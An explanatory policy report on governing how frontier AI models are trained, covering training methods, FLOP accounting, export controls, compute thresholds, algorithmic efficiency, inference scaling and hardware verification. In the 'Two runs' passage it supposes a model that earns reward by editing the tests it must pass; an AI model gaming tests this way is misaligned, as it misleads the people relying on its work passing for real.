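# Regulating how frontier AI models are trained, beyond controls on computing hardware

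## Training algorithms and the ways governments control computing power

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They are very large neural networks that write prose and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with software tools. Few companies can build one, because training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Governments that want some control over training have mostly focused on computing power. They restrict who may buy the chips, ask who owns large clusters of them, and attach legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. These measures concern how much computing a developer does, while regulation of training methods concerns what the developer computes, on which data and towards which goal.

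A training run is one execution of a training algorithm on a set of chips. The algorithm is the full training method, which consists of the architecture, optimiser, data mixture, objective or reward, and order of the training stages. A run usually begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random, and it ends with a file of adjusted parameters, called the model's weights. Two developers with identical data centres can use very different training algorithms.

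### What the developer decides

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes nearly all of these choices for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters. The model is old by now, but this documentation makes it a good case to learn from.

The architecture is the layout of the network. Meta used a Transformer with 126 layers. Transformers are the standard design for language models, and they process each piece of text in light of the pieces before it. Meta's model is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter to process every piece of text. The team chose this over a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, to keep training stable.

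Developers then choose the mixture of training data. They cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. About half of Llama 3's tokens were general knowledge, a quarter were mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code and 8% were text in languages other than English. The team chose these proportions by training small models on candidate mixtures and predicting how a large model would perform. During the main training run, it added more mathematics, more non-English text and more recent web pages. Filters removed duplicates, adult sites and pages full of personal information. The team credits its gains mainly to better data and larger scale, and says the architecture hardly changed from Llama 2.

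The objective of this long first stage, pre-training, is to predict the next token. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could follow, and the training code computes a loss:

L = −(1/D) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and D is the number of tokens. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the actual next token. The optimiser is the rule that turns this loss into small changes to the parameters. Meta used AdamW, with a step size that rose over the first 8,000 steps and then slowly fell.

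A rule that named AdamW in 2024 would already need rewriting, because developers change optimisers quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it had moved most of its network to a newer optimiser, Muon, for faster and more stable training, and kept AdamW for the rest. Within months, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described another change, a version of Muon that handles separately each of the parallel units ("heads") that a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that this version performed better than the ordinary one.

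The order of the training stages also matters. The Llama 3 team added long documents only late in pre-training, because the computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of a document's length. In a final phase, the team reduced the step size to zero and gave more weight to very high-quality text. As a test, it added the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks to this phase. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, while the 405-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed. So changing the data late in training can substantially alter a model, at least a small one, with very little computation.

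A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet follow instructions. Developers train it to do so through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selected set of examples. Meta ran six rounds of fine-tuning. Annotators compared pairs of answers, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. For each prompt, the team typically sampled 10 to 30 answers, kept the one with the best score, and trained the model to imitate it. The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

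Reinforcement learning uses a reward more directly. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a reward r(x, y) scores it, and the optimiser changes the parameters to raise the average score, E[r(x, y)]. The reward can be a learned model of what people prefer, or a short program that checks whether code passes its tests. The Llama Team tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, but chose DPO because it needed less computation and gave better results. With either method, the developer has to decide what counts as a good answer, and the model's later behaviour depends heavily on that choice.

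### Counting the computation

Writers on AI policy often name three technical inputs to AI progress: computing power, data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues call these the "AI triad" in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and add that all three require people. Computing power is the easiest of the three to quantify. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts.

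A simple formula gives the total for a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the network. To process one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error costs about twice as much again, another 4. For Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens:

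C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is the figure Meta published. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula this way.

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the same total. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and at that scale each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or about 41% of its peak. At that rate, the whole run would have taken about 67 days. An inspector can use this relationship as a cross-check, because the N and D that a developer declares determine, within some margin, how many chip-hours it must have used.

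Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start. Meta fixed its compute budget first, then trained a series of small models, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each, to learn how best to divide the budget between parameters and tokens. The fitted curve gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and the team chose values close to these. Lawyers have found it harder to define which computation counts as training than to measure the amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

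### Why regulators chose computing power

Data, code and finished weights are files, so anyone who holds them can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner keeps them. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing computing power on how chips differ from these files. They argue that chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that their supply chain is concentrated.

Large training runs are detectable because they use so many chips and so much electricity. Sixteen thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw more than 11 megawatts before cooling. The Llama Team reported that when all its chips paused or restarted together, the data centre's demand could change by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the power grid. Computing power is also quantifiable, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* stresses that regulators can have an estimate before training and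 verify it afterwards. Very few firms design leading AI chips, manufacture them, or build the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns, so a government with authority over a few suppliers can affect nearly every buyer.

Excludability means that a seller can keep a chip from someone, since a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Of the four properties, this one looks weakest in practice. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months despite US restrictions. Smugglers typically import the chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on. Still, a crate of chips is far harder to smuggle than a file, and the argument rests on that comparison.

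Another reason to base rules on computation is that only well-funded developers can pay for the largest training runs, so a rule with a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. Sastry and colleagues caution that training computation is only a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and they list rules on training data, technical methods and personnel as separate tools of AI governance.

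### The hardware-based controls in outline

Export controls are the oldest and most developed of these measures. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it updated the restrictions a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 2026, loosened the policy for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. Officials now review applications to sell these chips to China case by case, where before they presumed refusal. A chip qualifies for this review if its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is under 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Shipments of a product to China and Macau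 may not exceed half of what its seller ships to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications before export.

Customers can also rent chips without importing them. In November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule on this remote access, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12 million TPP of access to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. This threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed Meta achieved, 750 chips would take about four years to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run, so the threshold is well below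 the size of a frontier cluster. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. About 40 countries were already under such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Governments have less experience with registering large clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, four times the size of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. Sastry and colleagues have proposed an international registry of AI chips. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports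 and power use.

On-chip mechanisms would build the control into the processor. Location checks are the closest to being used. In the version Transformer describes, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which sends back a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Nvidia and other firms had called chip tracking untested, but Nvidia now requires cloud providers outside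 the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its own tracking software. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Sastry and colleagues describe ideas that go further, such as chips that physically cannot join a large network or that need several parties' consent before a large training run, but they say some of these ideas still need fundamental research.

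Unlike these controls, a compute threshold places duties on a developer based on how much computation a training run used. Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government and share safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less computation than the order's general threshold, but more than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that regulators use a threshold as a first filter, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

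### Two runs with the same meter reading

Suppose two developers each train a model like Llama 3.1 405B, using the same architecture, the same 15.6 trillion tokens, and the same kind and number of chips. Both then add reinforcement learning on programming tasks, during which the model generates a trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so this stage adds 8 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings each developer's total to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

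Run A and Run B differ only in the reward, which may mean a difference of a dozen lines of code between the two training algorithms. In Run A, the model earns a point if its code passes the tests and a checking program confirms that it didn't alter the tests or the rest of the computer. In Run B, it earns the point whenever the tests pass. A model in Run B can therefore score by editing the tests, and if it does so during training, the optimiser will reinforce that behaviour.

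In principle, a meter on the chips would record the same number of operations, hours and power draw for both training runs. In practice, the totals would differ because different rewards lead models to write longer or shorter answers, but an inspector could not tell from the size of the difference which developer had guarded its tests. Export licences, cluster registers, location checks and thresholds would therefore apply to both runs in the same way.

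The two cases are the same at the hardware level, which consists of chips, cables and electricity. They differ at the level of algorithm and software, which covers the training code, the data and the reward. Anyone who can open the right file can see the difference, but outsiders ordinarily don't have access. The people who do are at the organisational level, which comprises the developer and whoever operates its computers. This level includes the engineers who wrote the reward, the managers who approved it and the logs of the run, and a government can question the companies involved.

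## What measures of computing power miss about training

Run A and Run B used the same amount of computation but could still produce models that behave differently. Two models can also have similar abilities even though one took a tenth or a hundredth of the other's computation to train, because its developer had better methods or data. These gaps widen as training methods and data improve, while a legal threshold set in FLOP stays fixed unless the legislature changes it.

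### How a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given capability. Suppose it improves by a factor g every year. A capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is the level in the EU's AI Act, then needs

C(t) = 10²⁵ / gᵗ

after t years. The difficulty is in finding g.

The usual historical estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× per year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors that dealt mainly with pre-training in models from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It estimates 16× or 60× per year, depending on the averaging method. The table applies yearly rates of 3×, 6× and 16× over two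 years, with 6× as an illustrative middle value.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | FLOP needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6× | Illustration | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 16× | MIRI's median | 3.9 × 10²² | 10 months |

The same arithmetic applies to chips. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have used 16,384 H100s for about 67 days. After two years of progress at 3× a year, roughly 1,800 H100s could train a model of equal ability in the same time. At 6× a year it would take about 455, and at 16× only 64. The American rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100s, so at either of the faster rates, a cluster below that threshold would be enough. "Equal ability" here means equal test scores. Models with equal scores can still differ in ability, but estimates of g usually rest on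 test scores.

### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI measured catch-up progress, the rate of decline in the computation a developer needs to reach a level someone else has already reached. This is the right quantity for a threshold because the worry is that a capability which once took a regulated training run will later take an unregulated one. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the analyst lists each model that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model that reached it. The analyst then plots the logarithm of that computation against release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly reduction at that score. The median reduction across scores is 16× per year. The average using the analyst's subjective weights is 60×, which means the computation needed halves every two months. MIRI expected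 a reduction of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Lines of this kind often pass through only a handful of points, because developers often don't disclose their training computation and benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the top. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, mentions some lines that imply growth of 30,000× a year and treats them as outliers. The main alternative is to fit one statistical model to all the data, relating computation, ability and date, but the result then depends on the model's assumptions. The survey's author had assumed in an earlier paper that all developers have equally good software on any given date, and accepts that an objection from Parker Whitfill may be "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill argued that the true growth rate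 could be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate efficiency gains with fewer assumptions than earlier work. It places models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, and it does not assume in advance how ability grows with time or computation. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

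The 3× and 16× estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 3× figure describes mostly pre-training, before reasoning models existed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025, and a study of open models that corrected for cheaper hardware found around 3×. MIRI's period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which raised scores sharply with little extra training. Some recent models also score higher partly because their training targeted the benchmarks, which inflates any rate based on those scores.

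Epoch AI surveyed published estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls, and their error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year. The survey author's best guess, counting post-training, is 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. After two years at the rates in that narrower range, a capability that once required 10²⁵ FLOP would require between 4 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²⁴. A legislature can't write a dependable automatic adjustment from numbers about 600 times apart. It would need tests of actual models before moving the threshold.

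### Computation that the count leaves out

In a post written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that training now consists of several kinds of computation, that they differ in how much ability they add, and that the legal definitions leave some of them out. Epoch AI considers this a bigger problem than improvements in pre-training, which regulators could handle by updating the compute threshold from time to time. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training computation, so it hardly mattered how the rest was counted.

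Reasoning training changed this. It is a form of post-training, largely reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 probably started from the older GPT-4o and probably needed less than 10% extra training computation, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% in its high setting. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Epoch expects that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same computation for more pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example. It scored 10% on a mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training.

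Reinforcement learning does not always yield large gains per FLOP. xAI reportedly used about as much computation on it as on pre-training for its model Grok 4, around 10²⁶ FLOP, but Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, judges that performance did not improve significantly. A threshold that adds the stages together counts every FLOP equally, regardless of how much it improves the model.

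Distillation is harder to account for. A smaller "student" model learns to reproduce a large "teacher" model's outputs on text, including the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token. These outputs carry more information than the text alone, so the student learns more per FLOP. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the original training computation. Meta similarly trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a larger model named Behemoth.

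Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs involves three uses of computation: training the teacher, generating its outputs, and training the student. Epoch AI finds that current policies typically count only the last. If a company uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a student, the student falls below the EU threshold, even though most of its capabilities came from a teacher well above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays a warning by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

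The EU AI Act handles synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, better than US Executive Order 14110 did, because it counts the computation used to generate that data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much computation as the whole pre-training budget, an unusually high share. But developers now also use models to filter and rewrite existing data, and Kimi K2's developers used them to build entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It isn't obvious which of these uses a rule about "synthetic data generation" covers.

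Measures of computing power also leave out reward models, although a model's behaviour depends heavily on them. Developers may generate millions of answers to build one. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Finally, measures of training computation miss abilities added after training. OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher when it could use tools, with no change to its weights. A coding product such as Anthropic's Claude Code gets much of its ability from the software around the model. A threshold on training computation was never meant to measure these gains, but people use the whole product, and regulators have to worry about what it can do.

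### Computation spent on thinking

A model also uses computation each time it answers a question, a process called inference. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and up to a point they do better with more steps. Ord distinguishes between using this extra inference in deployment, to answer customers' questions, and using it in training, to produce material from which the next model learns. Legal measures of computing power count the inference used in training but mostly omit the inference used in deployment.

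Ord gives the example of a deployed model that was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP but performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times more inference. Its training computation is still below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and the 10²⁶ threshold in California's AI safety law. The extra inference can also be spread across many sites, whereas a large pre-training run benefits from one big cluster, so Ord expects export controls and the monitoring of large data centres to become somewhat less effective too.

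*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this worry against public benchmark results. The work was part of a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed a treaty built on such thresholds. The study groups models by estimated training computation and compares how many tokens each group needs to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports that using one order of magnitude less training computation requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2 orders of magnitude. At these rates, a model trained with a thousandth of the computation would need about 3,000 to 16,000 times as much inference to reach the same score.

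So the rate at which Ord's example substitutes inference computation for training computation is about right, but how far that substitution can continue is still disputed. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened out beyond some number of tokens in every release period, and that models with more training computation scored higher at any given inference budget. For example, OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times more training computation and scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times more from each additional token, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. Ord accepts that scores plateau, but expects companies to keep raising the number of tokens at which this happens.

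A jump from 10²⁴ to the level of 10²⁷ therefore looks unlikely with today's techniques. A jump of one order of magnitude looks realistic, and would bring a model from just under the EU's threshold close to the American one of 10²⁶. The evidence is thin, though. Outsiders estimated the training computation for most closed models, the tests are weighted towards science and mathematics, and the study did not cover repeated sampling, in which a system generates many answers and picks the best. On most of the benchmarks, models can also use more tokens than before until their scores stop rising.

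To use inference in training, a developer lets a model think at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to play better, and its network then learned to predict what the search would choose. The final version reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, which is professional strength.

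Nobody has shown that this works as well for language models, where most questions lack an outcome as clear as winning a game of Go. Ord noted in October 2025 that the lack of a known success was a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for it are in place, because the cost of running a model through the Artificial Analysis index fell by a median of 73× a year (other ways of averaging give anything from 27× to 32,000×). Long reasoning traces are therefore becoming cheap to produce. Public data don't show whether companies are training models on these traces and repeating the process with the improved models.

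FLOP counting handles this case better, because the EU's Act counts inference during training as training, which would push such a model over the threshold. As Ord reads the Act, however, the threshold triggers oversight only when the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could repeat the loop several times and hold a much stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing.

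Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, for example 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training alongside the general 10²⁶. That would catch more of the models that warrant regulation, but the rule would be less clear. Regulators could also test capabilities directly, with a generous inference budget. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to classify a model on that basis, and the Act's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

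### If larger pre-training runs stop paying

Thresholds and chip controls both rest on the assumption that the strongest models come from the largest training runs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers what would happen to these policies if that stopped being true. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of ability a developer can reach by enlarging pre-training alone. In November 2024, news outlets reported that the leading companies had been disappointed by their latest large runs. One explanation was a shortage of good text. By one estimate, the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion.

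If there is such a ceiling on useful pre-training compute, the leading companies would reach it and stop needing ever more chips for pre-training. Demand would weaken while chips kept improving, so the cost of reaching the ceiling would fall and more firms would get there, including firms that export controls were meant to hold back. Further progress would depend on new methods or better data, which are much harder to predict than the return on a larger cluster. Regulators who had been watching a few rich companies would have to watch many, and would know less about what each was likely to produce. Caputo concludes that they might have to follow lines of research as well as companies, because there will be fewer promising techniques than firms trying them.

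The claim that demand for chips will slacken is the most doubtful step in the argument. Reasoning training needs chips too, and Epoch AI reported that the computation used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. Caputo acknowledges that inference or synthetic data might become a new form of scaling that favours the same large companies, that chips designed for inference might become the new bottleneck, and that developers might overcome the shortage of data. In any of these cases, rules about computing power would still be largely useful, but they would need to count different computation. If human ideas turn out to be the main source of progress, Caputo thinks regulation may have to oversee research and development itself.

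### What chips and data centres could report

Better tools might close some of these gaps. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation and have no independent technical way to check them. The paper reviews 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the technical feasibility of each.

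| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, site inspections, export controls, reporting above a compute threshold |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, off-switches inside chips |
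| Speculative | An idea without a clear route to building it | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

Several mechanisms appear under more than one rating because a simple version exists but a strong one doesn't. One example is software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power draw and network traffic. It reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model under cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to evade detection. Ansari's text and summary table also rate controls on chipmaking equipment differently, as "currently deployable" in one and "near-term" in the other.

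The deployable mechanisms mostly show that a large computation took place, where it took place and who paid for it. To check a claim about the training itself, an inspector needs evidence of what the chips computed, but the developer wants to keep its data, code and weights secret. This conflict is one reason the tools for checking such claims are immature. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run a program and certify the result without revealing the contents. Nvidia's H100 has one, but at the time of Ansari's review it did not work across several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

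Proof-of-training protocols instead have the developer save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector then picks a few segments, repeats the training for each from its starting copy, and checks that it produces the next copy. Purely mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the model would be far too slow at this scale, so under one proposal both sides would agree on a neutral cluster for the checking. Existing protocols rely on rules of thumb, and researchers have not yet proved them secure.

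Another obstacle is that the owner physically possesses the chip. Current security features protect cloud customers from one another and were not designed to resist someone who can open the case. Ansari argues that governance hardware needn't be tamper-proof. Attacking thousands of chips one by one is impractical even for a state, so it may be enough for tampering to leave traces an inspector can find. The more serious danger is that a state could plant a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

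Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Governments can require such features only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that period to end between 2032 and 2036. Methods for spreading a training run over separate sites are also improving, which weakens controls that assume a single large, visible data centre. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, without a survey of engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have said. Nvidia now requires many cloud providers to run its tracking software, so location checks have already moved faster than "near-term" suggests.

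Even perfect on-chip counting would not distinguish Run A from Run B. Proof of training could in principle do so, because repeating a segment of reinforcement learning requires running the reward code. An inspection could also distinguish them if inspectors were allowed to examine the training code as well as count the chips. Ansari rates site inspections as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

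### The case for keeping thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds concede many of these points. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training computation "an imperfect proxy for risk" and say it should not decide on its own which safeguards a developer must adopt. They propose it as a first filter. A company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine its model, and the results should determine its other obligations. A first filter has to be cheap to measure and available early. Training computation meets both requirements, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they can't be run until a model exists.

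"Effective compute" multiplies the actual computation by the gain in efficiency since some base year, which would correct the drift directly. If efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the base year would count as 9 × 10²⁴. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy than raw computation but much harder to measure, and the spread of estimates for g shows this difficulty.

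How well a computing threshold works depends on what a regulator wants to find. Training computation still identifies the few developers at the frontier fairly well. Epoch AI and Ord both expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest budgets, and techniques such as heavy inference help large models too. But the training computation of leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations also captures more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. If the regulator instead wants to find every model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold misses more of them each year because that ability takes less and less computation to train.

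Heim and Koessler give reasons for both lowering and raising the computing threshold. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it. Evidence that models above the threshold are mostly harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would a growing number of small firms that cross it and have to bear the cost. Part of their 2024 advice is outdated. They recommended counting only pre-training computation because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. For Grok 4, however, reinforcement learning reportedly took about as much computation as pre-training.

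Another reply is that the drift may depend on scale. The formula at the start of this section assumes that a better method reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which it did not. They compared how much training computation Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times more computation than the Transformer at a modest target, and 29 times more at a more demanding one. The choice of optimiser, by contrast, seemed to save about the same factor at every size tested.

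Newer training methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the saving grows 2.6 times with each tenfold increase in computation. According to Epoch AI, if that pattern continues to 10²³ FLOP, the total saving would exceed 20,000×. Most of it would come from the move to Transformers and a better division of the budget between parameters and training tokens, and most other innovations would contribute little. Much of the measured progress would then come from companies building bigger clusters and getting larger savings from a few old ideas. Someone with a small cluster would gain far less, and the computation needed for a given capability would fall below the threshold more slowly than the frontier figures imply. On this account, the yearly gain at 10²³ FLOP is only 2.23×. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold,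 would take 2 × 10²⁴ in two years.

This is only one study, and its LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its figure for 10²³ FLOP is extrapolated across six orders of magnitude or more. The study also leaves out post-training and improvements in data, and Epoch suspects that better data explains a large part of the progress since GPT-2. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, that would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, which is hard to attribute to their architectures because they are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

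Epoch also notes that models improved over the most recent year without much growth in training computation, and better data explains this more easily than methods that help only at large scale. If that is right, small developers can benefit from much of the progress, since they can train on good data or on another model's outputs without owning a large cluster.

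## Why training methods are hard to observe and software limits are easy to undo

If better data and methods explain much of the recent progress in AI, a regulator needs to know how visible they are to outsiders. Visibility is whether an outsider can detect that a developer is using a training method or has broken a rule about it. Reversibility is whether someone can undo a step. A restriction is weak if the company it binds can remove it, and a disclosure is risky because nobody may be able to take it back. Both tests apply to any legal instrument aimed at training, from a duty to keep documents to an order to stop a training run.

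### How little hardware a new method needs

New training methods would be easier to notice if inventing them always took a large cluster. To check how often a large cluster was needed, MIRI researcher Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their training in detail. The list includes methods inherited from earlier Llama and DeepSeek models. It covers only methods the developers used, even if other researchers rarely cite them.

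For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper, mainly by adding up the computation for every model the researchers had trained. He also recorded the combined peak speed of their chips. The inventors of the Transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. Eight H100s, at the speed Meta sustained for Llama 3, could repeat that computation in about three and a half hours.

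| Method | Purpose | FLOP for the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Standard architecture for language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| AdamW | Optimiser | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention | Relating tokens to one another faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM | Training with less precise, cheaper numbers | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Sequence parallelism | Splitting the work on a text among chips | Negligible | 350 |
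| Multi-head latent attention | Saving memory on long texts | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |

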